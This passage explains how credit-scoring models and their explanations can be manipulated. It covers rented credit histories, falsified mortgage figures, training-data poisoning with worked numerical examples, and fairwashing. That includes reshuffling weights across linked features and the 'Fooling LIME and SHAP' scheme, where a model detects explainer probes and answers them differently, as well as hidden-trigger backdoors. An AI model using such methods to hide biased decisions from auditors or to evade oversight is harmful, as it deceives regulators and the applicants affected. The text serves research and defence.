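An American cardholder can add another person to the account as an authorised user, who may spend on the card but does not owe the debt. The account's whole history then appears on that person's credit record, including the period before they were added. This reporting practice goes back to a federal rule from the 1970s meant to help married women whose joint accounts appeared only under their husbands' names. Card companies generally reported all authorised users without identifying the spouses, so scoring models had to treat all authorised users alike.

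In 2007, companies began selling places on strangers' accounts. The buyer got the account's credit history, but not a card or the account number. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, estimated how such a purchase would affect the buyer's credit score, using a model that Federal Reserve staff had built to imitate commercial scores. The model consists of three linear scorecards with binned inputs: one for people with at most two accounts, one for people with serious blemishes on their record, and one for everybody else. Scores are percentiles, so someone with a score of 45 ranks above about 45% of people.

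The researchers added a 16-year-old account to each of 232,467 real credit records. The account had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. The average score rose by 6.9 points, but among people with at most two accounts of their own, it rose from 44.6 to 64.0. Half of the people in this group who started with a subprime score, the category for the riskiest borrowers, moved into a better category. Among subprime borrowers with two or more recent late payments, only about 8% moved up to the next category.

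These gains were simulated for an unusually good account, and the simulation did not measure how many people bought one or how often the buyers defaulted. Buying an account is still the closest parallel in consumer credit to the coordinated attack described earlier. One purchase can lengthen a person's credit history, raise their total limit and lower their overall utilisation, all of which usually help. The buyer doesn't need to know the model's weights, because the seller has already chosen an account that looks good on every measure.

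The form of the score matters more here than at the bank or in Colombia. A scorecard gives the same points for an account opened 16 years ago whether the applicant is 50 or 20. A model that considers features in combination could learn that such an old account is unusual for someone so young. An analyst could also add that combination to a scorecard by hand, or have a clerk check for it.

The scoring companies chose different remedies. VantageScore, which the three big American credit bureaus developed, leaves out authorised-user accounts. Equifax, one of the three, said in a statement carried by the trade publication insideARM that the trick had never affected VantageScore or Equifax's own Risk Score 3.0. Fair Isaac, which makes the FICO score, acted after major lenders complained, according to American Banker's *Crackdown on piggybacking creates unintentional woes*. *Piggybacking to boost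 FICO scores* reports that the company's FICO 08 model still counts authorised-user accounts for genuine relatives and tries to filter out people who paid to be added, using a method that Fair Isaac has not disclosed.

Avery and his co-authors also tested the stricter remedy by rebuilding their model without these accounts. Its ability to separate good borrowers from bad hardly changed, falling from 57.1 to 57.0 on one standard measure. But the scores of authorised users with at most two accounts of their own fell by 5.2 points on average, and the model's predictions worsened more for people with few accounts than for most others. For a young person with a parent's card, the shared account may be real evidence of the support they can count on.

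Neither remedy has ended the trade. ProSight, a financial industry association, calls it a continuing problem that is "not technically illegal" and says it also helps criminals build up invented identities.

### False figures in mortgage applications

Mortgage applicants have misreported their assets without needing to know any formula. Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, found that significantly more borrowers reported personal assets just above a round number than just below it. Those just above were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their payments, in a sample where 20% of all borrowers did. Among borrowers whose assets were unverified, the difference was more than 40 points.

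The missing money can't explain a gap that large, because someone who claims 50,000 but has 49,000 is barely poorer than they say. Some of these borrowers probably had far less than they claimed, and people willing to misstate one figure may have misstated others. A score that is linear in assets handles this badly because it gives slightly more credit for 50,000 than for 49,000, even though borrowers just above the threshold are much riskier than those just below it. But overstating assets would raise an applicant's score in any model that rewards them, not only a linear one.

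Others in the mortgage chain also falsified information. *Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) studied loans from a major American mortgage bank between 2004 and 2008. It attributes much of the bank's trouble to its reliance on outside brokers, who tended to bring in weaker loans, and on loans that required little documentation, which led to false information about borrowers. Banks then misdescribed loans to the investors who bought them. *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, by Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, estimates that misstatements of two loan characteristics could have forced banks to buy back up to $160 billion of mortgages.

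#### Figures for 2025 and 2026

Current figures come mainly from Cotality, a property data company whose software screens American mortgage applications for signs of fraud. It estimated that one application in 116 was suspicious in the second quarter of 2025, the highest risk level in over three years (National Mortgage News, *Mortgage fraud risk rising as housing market struggles*). HousingWire reported one in 129 for the first quarter of 2026. Cotality's *Mortgage fraud risk rises due to high mortgage rates* (2026) gives one in 119 for the second quarter, including one in 44 for investment properties and one in 27 for buildings with several homes.

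These are alerts from a predictive model, not proven cases, and their frequency depends on the type of loan. Home purchase loans set off more alerts than refinancing, and their share of applications rose from 59% in the first quarter of 2026 to 72% in the second. If each type of loan had kept its 2025 alert rate, that shift would have raised the overall rate by about 4%, roughly half of the actual rise.

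Misreported income does not appear to explain the rise in Cotality's mortgage fraud index. In the second quarter of 2026, all of Cotality's measures, including income fraud, were lower than a year earlier, except the one for property that applicants had failed to disclose. The overall index rose again in the third quarter (Sexton, 2026, *Mortgage fraud risk rises again as new category takes top spot*). Baynes (2026), in *A new category leads mortgage fraud risk gains in Q3*, links the spread of application fraud to the growing maturity of AI.

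It is much less clear how many applicants submit forged or AI-generated documents. Cotality's index covers identity, income, occupancy, property, transactions and undisclosed property debt, but has no separate category for forgeries. A fake payslip would count as income fraud if the software detected it. In April 2026, Inside Mortgage Finance reported that officials at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy American mortgages, considered fraud rare but increasingly sophisticated. Good forgeries are the least likely to set off an alert, so successful forgeries could be rising even if the index falls.

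### What verification catches

Requiring documents changes which figures people falsify. At the European bank, officers had to file proof of an applicant's salary, and the bank later checked a random sample of files. Officers needed a document to support invented income or assets, but not to leave out a debt. As Berg and colleagues expected, the changes that predicted default were reductions in debts and costs. Officers also made fewer attempts for existing customers, because those customers' ratings depended more on account records that officers could not edit.

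A lender can find omitted debts only by checking sources other than the application. Cotality's alerts use this approach to flag a self-described first-time buyer who seems to own a house already, or a supposed second home close to the applicant's main one. Colombia later took a similar approach. Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights organisation, describes an agreement that gave the government access to estimates of people's incomes based on credit bureau data. It also criticises the new system because it excluded poor people who refused to supply information, and because people could face legal action over inconsistent answers.

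Checks on individual files do little against insiders who handle the data, but insiders leave patterns across many files, such as the break at 47 and the thousands of identical answers in Colombia. At the European bank, the official systems kept only the last attempt for each application. One risk management system archived every attempt, mostly without the officers' knowledge, but the bank had rarely used it. A report on applications that passed on the third or fourth attempt within minutes would have cost the bank very little and worked with any kind of model.

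A rented credit history passes every accuracy check because the account exists and its record is correct, but a lender can no longer draw the same conclusions about the borrower from that record.

### True figures that lost their meaning

The same thing can happen to a whole market without anyone entering a false number. Before the 2008 financial crisis, statistical models badly underestimated how many American subprime borrowers would default. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) traces part of this error to securitisation, in which lenders sell their loans to investors. Lenders sold about 30% of new subprime loans this way in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

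A lender that keeps a loan has reason to ask whether the borrower's job is secure. A lender planning to sell the loan has little reason to ask, because investors can't verify the answer and so won't pay for that information. Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and deposit, but 20 of them have insecure jobs. Of those 20, 40% would default, compared with 10% of the others. A lender that asks about jobs refuses the 20, so a model trained on its loans predicts that borrowers with that score and deposit will default 10% of the time. A lender that doesn't ask lends to all 100, and 16% default. The model's prediction is then far too low, even though every figure in the files is true.

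To test this, Rajan and his co-authors fitted a logistic regression to loans from 1997 to 2000. Its main inputs were the credit score, the interest rate, the type of loan and the loan-to-value ratio, which compares the loan with the value of the home. They used the model to predict defaults within two years on loans made from 2001 to 2006. The model predicted too few defaults, and the error grew as securitisation spread. The error was largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits, the people a lender would have learned most about by asking. When they fitted and tested the model within the earlier period, the average error was close to zero.

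Lenders had also come to rely more on the figures that investors could see. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost half by 2006.

A more complex model would probably have failed in much the same way. If no input records whether a borrower's job is secure, no method can learn from the old loans how much that omission will matter in the new ones.

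This explanation does not rule out fraud. Income was not an input to the model, so overstated incomes could not have distorted its predictions directly. But an inflated valuation makes the loan-to-value ratio look lower than it is. The proportion of loans with little documentation also rose from about 25% to 45% over the period. If false statements became more common among those loans, the model would have underestimated their defaults for that reason too. Its errors were smaller for loans with full documentation, which fits both explanations.

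House prices also fell in the later years, so Rajan and his co-authors added the change in prices after each loan to the model. They also refitted it on more recent loans as they became available. About half the error remained. Retraining helps only if the latest loans are a good guide to the next ones, and here lenders kept changing how they chose borrowers.

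## Changing the weights through the training data

Whoever supplies the records a lender uses to retrain its model has some influence over the weights, and poisoning is the use of false records to exploit that influence. The explanation of a poisoned model remains faithful because it still shows what the model used, even though what the model learned about who repays is wrong.

### How a few records pull a weight

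Least squares, the usual way to fit a linear model to a numerical outcome, chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. Suppose a model uses card utilisation, x, to predict the share of payments a borrower makes on time, y. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, the weight on x is the sum of xy over all records, divided by the sum of x². A record at x = 1 and y = 1 adds only 1 to the sum of xy, while a record at x = 4 and y = 3 adds 12.

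Suppose that in 100 honest records the sum of x² is 100 and the sum of xy is −30. The weight is −0.30, so higher utilisation goes with worse repayment. An attacker then adds three records at x = 4 and y = 3. The sum of xy becomes −30 + 36 = 6 and the sum of x² becomes 100 + 48 = 148, which gives a weight of 6/148, or +0.04. (If the model also refits its constant, the weight is +0.03.) Utilisation 0.3 above average used to lower an applicant's score by 0.09 and now raises it by 0.01. High card balances can no longer appear among the reasons for a refusal, although the 100 honest records have not changed.

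The number of false records the attacker needs grows in proportion to the size of the file. With 150,000 honest records that follow the same pattern, the attacker would need more than 3,750 false ones. Less extreme false records are harder to spot, but the attacker needs more of them. In the original example, it would take 11 records at x = 2 and y = 1.5 instead of three. A single record at x = 6 and y = 6 would also be enough, and one record can shift a least-squares weight by any amount if it is sufficiently extreme.

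Logistic regression gives an attacker less freedom because the outcome can only be repayment or default. Each record's effect on a weight is proportional to the feature's value times the gap between the outcome, recorded as 0 or 1, and the predicted probability. The gap can't exceed 1, but the feature's value can be extreme. Suppose 70 of 1,000 borrowers default, and the defaulters' average utilisation is half a standard deviation above the average for all borrowers. If utilisation is the only feature, adding 30 false records of defaulters who used almost none of their card limits would reverse its weight. An attacker who instead added false records of borrowers who used nearly all of their limits and repaid would need about 360. The average predicted probability of repayment is about 93%, so the gap is large for a false default and small for a false repayment.

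On a scorecard with bins, an absurdly high income counts no more than any other income in the top bin. However, the points for a bin are easy to change if it has few people in it. If a bin contains 100 borrowers, four of whom defaulted, adding four false defaulters roughly doubles its share of all defaults. On a card where 20 points double the odds of repayment and the feature has a weight of 1, this lowers the score of everybody in the bin by about 20 points.

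### Why some data resist poisoning

The damage from poisoning depends heavily on the data. Suya, Zhang and colleagues ran the strongest known attacks against support vector machines and logistic regression in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023). The attackers knew all the training data and could add false records amounting to 3% of it. The table shows the results for support vector machines; those for logistic regression were similar.

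| Task | Error before the attack | Rise in error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.3 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 0.24 |
| High and low incomes in census data | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.7 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.4 | 0.14 |
| Pictures of dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.1 | 0.05 |
| Enron emails, spam or not | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.2 | 0.01 |

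The last two columns combine three properties of the data, all measured on the clean model's scores. Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes. Spread is how much scores vary within a class. When separation is large and spread is small, an attacker has to move the boundary a long way before it reaches many honest cases. Room is the distance between the lowest and highest scores that a permitted record could have. It limits how extreme a false record can be, and therefore how much any single one can shift the model. Suya and colleagues prove that the error after poisoning can't exceed the clean model's average loss plus the share of false records times the largest loss that one permitted record can cause.

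Good accuracy on clean data does not protect a model from poisoning. When the researchers removed the emails closest to the boundary, the clean error fell to 0.2%, but the same amount of poison still raised it by 33 points. They caution that the three properties correlate with the damage but have not been shown to cause it.

Credit data seem to be weak on separation, because people who repay and people who default look so alike on paper. But they limit an attacker's room to insert extreme values, since utilisation rarely goes far outside the range from 0 to 100% and lenders can cap incomes or put them into bins. Of the six tasks, the census data are the most like a loan file, and they were among the hardest to poison. However, these tests measured errors rather than changes in the weights. If two features nearly duplicate each other, false records can shift weight from one to the other, changing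 the reasons applicants receive with little effect on the error rate.

### Attacks on loan data and on the choice of features

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, attacked linear models that predict the interest rates of Lending Club loans, house prices and doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Their program adds some false records to the training data, retrains the model, and measures how much worse its predictions become. It then changes each false record slightly to make the predictions worse still, and repeats. Earlier attacks had adjusted only the features of false records, but this one could also adjust their outcomes.

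The loans were the hardest of the three to poison. When a fifth of the records were false, the best attack on LASSO produced a typical error of about 19% of the range of interest rates, compared with 16% for an older attack. The researchers' explanation is that the loans fitted a straight line badly to begin with, so false records did not stand out much from honest ones. On data that fitted better, the attacks could increase the average squared error more than 150-fold. In the medical data, they changed half of the patients' predicted doses by at least 139% with LASSO. Even 8% false records were enough to change half of the doses by 75%.

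An attacker would not need to see the lender's training data. Jagielski and colleagues also designed false records using a different sample of loans, and these did about as much damage as records designed with the real training data. The records were meant to make predictions worse for everybody, though, whereas a fraudster would more likely want to make one kind of applicant look safe. The researchers did not test that.

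Poisoning can also change which features a model uses. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (2015), Xiao and co-authors attacked LASSO models that detect malicious PDF files. When they added less than 5% poisoned samples to the training data, the selection of features became almost random. LASSO is sensitive to poisoning because it gives a feature a weight of exactly zero unless the feature improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for using it. If statement-date utilisation and its three-month average predict default almost equally well, a few records can decide which one stays in the model. A lender can't cite a feature that has dropped out, so applicants with the same files would get different reasons depending on which feature stayed.

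### When an honest result depends on a few records

A weight can depend on a handful of records even if nobody has tampered with the data. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, asked how few records one would have to drop from a study to reverse its conclusion. Surveys always miss some people, so a result that depends on 10 of 20,000 records may not hold for a slightly different population.

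Checking every possible set of records is impractical, because a file of 400 records contains over a billion sets of four. The method instead estimates how much each record influences the result, adds up the largest influences in the chosen direction, and removes those records. Running the analysis again shows whether the conclusion changes. If it does, this proves the conclusion is fragile, even if the estimate was rough.

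Several well-known findings depended on a small fraction of the data. In an experiment in Oregon, where a lottery gave people the chance to get public health insurance, the insurance appeared to improve all seven measures of health. Dropping between 0.3% and 1.2% of the participants reversed the sign of each effect. In a trial of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of 16,561 changed whether the loans seemed to raise or lower business profits. Removing 15 turned a weak negative effect into a statistically significant positive one. The Mexican estimate was smaller than its own standard error from the start, so its sign was never reliable. The Oregon results are more worrying because most of them were strongly significant by the usual tests.

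The usual tests don't detect this because standard errors shrink as a study grows, but the effect of dropping a fixed share of the records doesn't. If the influences of individual records follow a bell curve, dropping the most influential 1% moves an estimate by about four standard errors in a study of 22,000 people and by about ten in one of 150,000. A large dataset therefore makes a weight less sensitive to chance, but not to the selective loss of records. A weight is harder to change this way when the effect it measures is large compared with the variation around it.

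Removing outliers beforehand does not solve the problem either. In a study of cash payments to poor Mexican households, the researchers had excluded the better-off neighbours with the highest consumption. The estimated effects on the remaining neighbours still lost their statistical significance when Broderick and colleagues dropped three households. The estimated effects on the poor households, whose data the researchers had not trimmed, were much more robust.

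In the example with 100 honest records, making the weight of −0.30 positive would typically require dropping about 13 of them if the data follow a bell curve. After the attack, dropping just one of the three false records would make the weight negative again. The test would therefore flag the poisoned weight, but it would also flag a near-zero weight learned from honest records.

### What the audits can certify

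Failing to find a small decisive set doesn't prove that there isn't one. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) re-examined a study of imprisonment in the American South, which had reported that reversing its result would require removing at least 19% of the data. Freund and Hopkins reversed it by removing less than 6%, or 28 of 504 records. For simple trials that compare a treated group with an untreated one, they found a quick way to calculate the exact minimum number of records to remove. To erase a positive effect, one only has to consider removing the treated people with the best outcomes and the untreated people with the worst. Across seven trials of small loans, the minimum ranged from one household to 15.

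Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, ran 156 regressions on data from 506 Boston neighbourhoods, each predicting house values from two features. Some coefficients changed sign when the researchers removed fewer than ten neighbourhoods, while others provably kept their sign even with more than half removed. One regression predicted house values from crime and zoning for large plots. An older method removed 90% of the neighbourhoods before the zoning effect disappeared, which suggested the effect was very stable, but removing the 27% that had any such zoning was enough. The older method assessed neighbourhoods one at a time and so missed their combined effect.

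Moitra and Rohatgi's guarantees were practical only for two or three features. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) introduced two algorithms, ACRE and OHARE, that can handle hundreds of features. OHARE is designed for data with categories, such as a borrower's region or type of job. The table shows some of OHARE's results. The true minimum lies between the last two columns.

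| Effect | Records | Certified minimum to reverse the sign | Smallest reversing set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments on better-off neighbours, last period | 4,191 | 20 | 26 |
| Cash payments on poor households, last period | 10,368 | 178 | 555 |
| Insurance on days without health problems | 21,881 | 21 | 72 |
| Insurance on self-rated health | 23,361 | 77 | 257 |
| Democracy on the accuracy of growth figures | 3,895 | 29 | 110 |

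Even the most robust of these results depends on at most 5.4% of its records. The Boston regressions that held up after losing half the data must have had much stronger patterns. An artificial example by Freund and Hopkins also had a much stronger pattern, with a true slope of −2 and random errors half that size. Reversing the sign of that slope required removing 63 of 100 records.

Economists run these audits to check a single effect, whereas a lender relies on all of its model's weights at once. A heavy weight on late payments would probably pass the audit. Small weights and the weights on pairs of overlapping features are more likely to fail, and those features could still appear as the third or fourth reason for a refusal.

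### Who could poison a lender's data

An attacker would need 4,500 false records to add 3% to a file of 150,000 borrowers. To create each one, an outsider has to get a loan and then wait a year or more for the lender to record the outcome. False good borrowers have to make their payments, and false defaulters have to be approved first. People who can get thousands of loans without repaying them have little reason to change the lender's weights. A small lender with 1,000 past loans is more exposed, since 30 false records could be enough, and so is a lender that retrains often on recent applications.

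Insiders and data suppliers can change the training data without taking out any loans. An employee who can edit the file of past loans could add records, change outcomes or delete defaults. None of the studies described here documents a real attack of this kind on a lender. But the suspiciously similar poverty records in Colombia made up about 2.3% of the total, close to the share used in the laboratory tests. The officials there were trying to get benefits for particular families rather than change the weights.

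This kind of ordinary cheating can poison a model by accident. In the files where the European bank's loan officers had understated debts, defaults would be more common among people with apparently low debts. A model trained on those files would probably give debt too little weight. Honest applicants would then get explanations of their loan decisions based partly on the officers' false entries.

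### Screening and robust regression

A lender can remove suspicious records before training or use a method that limits their influence. Removing records far from the centre of their class gives only partial protection. In the Enron test, this reduced the error after poisoning from 34.8% to 28.8% but slightly raised the error on clean data.

Huber regression limits the influence of any record with a large prediction error. In the 100-record example, with a typical limit of 1.35 standard deviations and bell-curve data, the three false records would move the weight only from −0.30 to about −0.10. An attacker could make the weight positive by adding two more. Jagielski and colleagues used false records that resembled honest ones, and Huber regression sometimes did worse against their attacks than no defence. So did a method that tests whether each record harms the model's predictions, because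 any one record did too little harm to detect.

The same researchers proposed TRIM, which fits the model, keeps the records with the smallest prediction errors, refits the model on those, and repeats. The three false records would have errors of 2.84, larger than almost any genuine record's. Once the first is removed, the line tilts back and the other two have even larger errors. In the researchers' experiments, the average squared error after TRIM was at most 1% above the clean model's. They also proved that, if the procedure finds the best possible solution and there are at most a fifth as many false records as genuine ones, the model's squared error on most of the genuine records will be at most 1.25 times the clean model's. This guarantee doesn't cover individual weights. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) found that models could still lose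 considerable accuracy after TRIM had cleaned their data. A revised version, iTrim, did better almost every time.

TRIM would be risky for a model that predicts loan defaults. When only 7% of borrowers default, the worst-fitting records are mostly real defaulters whose files looked good. Using TRIM to drop the worst-fitting 3% of records could remove more than 40% of all defaulters, including those the lender most needs to learn from.

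A false record can also have a small error because it has already pulled the line towards itself. One record at x = 20 and y = 2 would change the weight in the example to +0.02 and have an error of only 1.6. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme case, in which one distant record among 1,001 changed a slope from about −1 to almost +1. The method of Broderick and colleagues missed it. A slower method, which calculates the exact effect of removing each record, drops the most influential one and repeats, passed all of the paper's tests. In a loan file, a simple limit on x would also catch such a record, as would checking any income in the millions against a tax record.

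Linear models have an advantage because anyone who reads the table of weights can see if high card debt has started to raise the score. A careful attacker would therefore shrink a weight instead of reversing it. To catch that, a lender could compare the weights before and after each retraining and trace any large change to the records that caused it. It could also run the dropping test on each weight, since the method of Broderick and colleagues also works for logistic regression. But the algorithms that certify a minimum are for least squares, so for most scorecards a lender can show that a weight is fragile but can't yet prove that it is safe.

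## Different weights that give the same decisions

False training records change decisions as well as the reasons given for them. A lender that wants to change only the reasons can more easily do so by shifting weight between two inputs that always move together, which leaves everyone's score the same.

### Moving weight between linked inputs

Suppose the lender in the loan example also records how much tax each applicant pays, and everyone pays the same share of their income. Each applicant's taxes and income are then the same number of standard deviations from the mean, so the refused applicant is at −0.2 on both. The score depends only on the sum of the two weights, so any pair that adds up to the original 0.5 gives the same result.

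| Weights on income and taxes | Income contributes | Taxes contribute | First reason for the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 | −0.10 | 0 | Debts too high relative to income |
| 2.5 and −2.0 | −0.50 | +0.40 | Income too low |
| −1.5 and 2.0 | +0.30 | −0.40 | Tax payments too low |

The applicant scores −0.65 in every row. Each reason is also faithful in the narrow sense that it correctly describes the formula's calculation, even in the last row, where a low income counts in the applicant's favour.

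The same trick works with any exact link. If v·x = c for every real applicant, the lender can choose any number λ and use the score

w·x + b + λ(v·x − c)

because the bracket is always zero. Loan files contain many such links. Total debt is the sum of card debt and other debt. A question about housing with the answers "own", "rent" and "other" becomes three columns, exactly one of which contains a 1, so they always add up to 1. Analysts usually drop one of the columns, since the data can't determine a single set of weights for all three. A feature with no links keeps its weight. However the lender reshuffles the others, late payments stay at −1.2.

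### Gender, income and taxes

In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) used such a link to disguise discrimination. Fairwashing means making a model look fairer than it is. Their imaginary bank uses logistic regression with two features: gender (1 for men and −1 for women), with a weight of 0.9, and income (scaled to a maximum of 1), with a weight of 0.1. With the cut-off at zero, the bank approves every man and refuses every woman, because income can add at most 0.1.

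The bank then adds a third feature, taxes, which equals 0.4 times income, and adds 1000 × (0, 0.4, −1) to the weights. Nobody's score changes, because 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for everybody. The table shows the result for a woman with an income of 0.3.

| Feature | Original weight | Disguised weight | Original contribution | Disguised contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
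| Income | 0.1 | 400.1 | +0.03 | +120.03 |
| Taxes | 0 | −1000 | 0 | −120.00 |
| Score | | | −0.87 | −0.87 |

Gender's share of the total size of the weights falls from 90% to less than 0.1%. A bar chart of the weights would show long bars for the two financial features and no visible bar for gender. If the bank reported the most negative contribution, it would tell this woman that she pays too much tax. If contributions were measured relative to the average applicant, as SHAP does, gender's would be the largest only for people whose income is extremely close to the average.

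The disguise works only on readers who compare the sizes of the weights. Gender's weight is still 0.9, because nothing else in the file is linked to gender. A man scores 1.8 more than a woman with the same income and taxes, which multiplies his odds by six. The two very large weights with opposite signs should also make an analyst suspicious.

The disguised model is also very easy to game. The woman could not get a loan under the original weights by misreporting her income, but under the new ones she only has to understate her taxes by 0.00087, or 22 a month if the highest income is 25,000. Even if everyone reported honestly, tax deductions would decide many loans under weights this large, because real tax rates vary with income and deductions. A bank could allow for larger deviations by using a multiple of 10 instead of 1000. For the same woman, taxes would then contribute −1.2, still more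 than gender's −0.9.

Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified. They first tested the method on two real credit datasets but could not publish the results under the data licences, so they generated artificial applicants instead. Using artificial applicants matters little for the weights, which don't depend on the applicants.

#### The general result

The same thing can happen in neural networks, where the relationships between inputs are curved and harder to see. Real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Training determines the model's output in that part, but not how the output changes in directions that lead away from it. A model's owner can therefore choose the slopes in those directions freely without changing the output for any real case. Many explanation methods measure the slope in every direction, including those, so changing these slopes changes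 the explanations.

Anders and colleagues prove that, for several common explanation methods, a model can be replaced by another that gives identical outputs on the data but has explanations close to any chosen target. If explanations are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, their average squared difference from the target is at most d/D, where D is the number of inputs and d is the number of directions in which the data vary. In experiments with image networks, they made the explanation for every picture resemble the number 42, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

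The theorem is much weaker for a loan file than for an image. An image has far more pixels (D) than directions in which real pictures vary (d), so d/D is tiny. For a loan file with 20 features and two exact links between them, d/D is 18/20, or 0.9, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The lender can still use the two links to change the explanation, but it can't produce whatever explanation it likes.

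#### Keeping only the directions in which the data vary

The researchers' repair removes the part of an explanation that has no effect on real cases. In the bank example, income and taxes always move together in the proportion 1 to 0.4, so the repair keeps only the part of their weights that points in that direction. The original weights of 0.1 and 0 become 0.086 and 0.034. The disguised weights of 400.1 and −1000 become the same two values, because the rest of them points in a direction in which applicants never differ. Gender's weight stays at 0.9, which is 88% of the total in both repaired models.

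These weights have the smallest L2 norm of all the weights that give the same scores, so a simpler way to get them is to fit a linear model to the scores with a slight L2 penalty. An auditor with the lender's scores and applicant records could do this and compare the resulting weights with the lender's.

In the image tests, explanations repaired in this way were considerably harder to manipulate, even for an attacker who knew about the repair. Finding the right directions can be slow, and took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for one set of colour photographs. The calculation is quick for a loan file, but features that are almost perfectly correlated are a problem. Two versions of card utilisation with a correlation of 0.98 still differ slightly, so a strict repair would not change their weights. The auditor has to decide how little variation to treat as zero, and the lender can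 dispute that decision.

### Equally accurate models

Ordinary sampling error could produce the lopsided weights of −1.5 and +0.6 on two versions of card utilisation, so strange weights do not prove deceit. But a deliberate disguise uses much larger weights than the scores require, and a lender would have trouble explaining how training produced them.

Even when no inputs are linked, several models can be about equally accurate, so a lender still has a choice. Unlike reshuffling weights, switching between these models may change some people's decisions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) measures how many people are affected. In its simplest example, 100 people differ on two yes/no features, with 25 people in each combination, and only those with exactly one of the features have a good outcome. Four linear classifiers tie for best, each correct for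 75 people. Any two give different decisions for 50 people, and no one gets the same decision from all four.

The researchers then looked for the largest disagreements among linear classifiers trained on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset. One classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best gave over 17% of people a different prediction, a figure they call discrepancy. Across all classifiers within that margin, 44% of people got a different prediction from at least one, a figure they call ambiguity.

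Discrepancy may be more limited for credit models. When two yes/no models disagree about a person, one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If the best credit model is wrong about 7% of borrowers and a competitor about 8%, they disagree about at most 15%. Ambiguity can be higher, because different competitors can change the decisions for different people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures to estimated risks by counting people whose estimate changes by at least a chosen amount, which suits lenders that set interest rates by risk.

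Two models can make the same decision but have different explanations for it. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP feature rankings of models with matching predictions, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rankings had a correlation below 0.5. The disagreement was greatest between different kinds of model, such as boosted trees and logistic regression. In one example, both models rated a defendant as high risk, but the main factor was prior convictions for boosted trees and age for logistic regression.

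Thackshanaramana's explanation is that trees can represent features that matter in combination, while a linear model has to spread their effect over separate weights. Part of the disagreement may have a simpler cause, which is that the models matched on yes/no predictions, while SHAP usually breaks down the score, and quite different scores can give the same prediction. Thackshanaramana also argues that tree models come to agree on their explanations as data accumulate. Linear models with exactly linked inputs don't have to, because if taxes are always 0.4 times income, no amount of data can separate their effects.

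### Explanations that probe a model with artificial inputs

LIME and SHAP explain a complex model by running it on made-up cases. LIME adds random noise to the applicant's file, and SHAP replaces some entries with values from other people. Either method can produce an applicant with a high income, no taxes and a debt-to-income ratio that contradicts both. A model's owner can exploit this by making the model apply one rule to real files and another to artificial ones.

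*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), by Slack and co-authors, showed how to hide a model's bias from these explanation methods. The attacker starts with a biased model and makes artificial versions of real records the same way LIME or SHAP does. The attacker then trains a second model to distinguish real records from artificial ones. The finished system sends real records to the biased model and the rest to a harmless one that uses features unrelated to race or gender. Real people therefore get biased decisions, while the explanation mostly describes the harmless model.

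The tests used COMPAS, data about violent crime in American communities, and German credit data. The biased models decided by race in the first two and by gender in the third. LIME and SHAP correctly ranked race or gender as the most important feature of the undisguised models. Both methods shifted the importance to unrelated features for the disguised versions, even though these gave almost the same decisions.

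The deception depends on how well the second model detects artificial records. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and measured this with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. LIME resisted the deception until the F1 score reached about 0.75, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to give misleading results at about 0.5 but got worse more gradually. The researchers also multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value, and this combined method resisted the deception better than either method alone. However, they did not build a detector aimed at the combined method, as a real attacker would.

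A scorecard can't contain such a switch, because it adds up fixed points and can't apply one rule to consistent files and another to inconsistent ones. But an applicant who receives only a list of LIME values can't tell whether the decision came from a scorecard or from a system with a switch. The explanations in these cases share a weakness because they all depend on what the model does with people who don't exist.

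#### Newer attacks and defences

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* proposes a defence that looks for the switch by comparing a model's answers to artificial inputs with its answers to the most similar real cases. Unusual answers suggest that the model treats the two kinds of input differently, and the method can leave those answers out of the explanation. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack on COMPAS and German credit data and proposes AXE, a test of explanations. Because AXE uses real data instead of artificial inputs, it can detect explanations that wrongly attribute the model's decisions to an unrelated feature.

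Other attacks don't need this switch. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, sorts attacks by whether they tamper with the input, the training data, the model or the surrounding system. Noppel also built models with a hidden trigger, a particular pattern in the input that makes them give the prediction and explanation the attacker chose. Without the pattern, the models give correct predictions and ordinary explanations, so an audit would miss the manipulation if none of its inputs contained the pattern.

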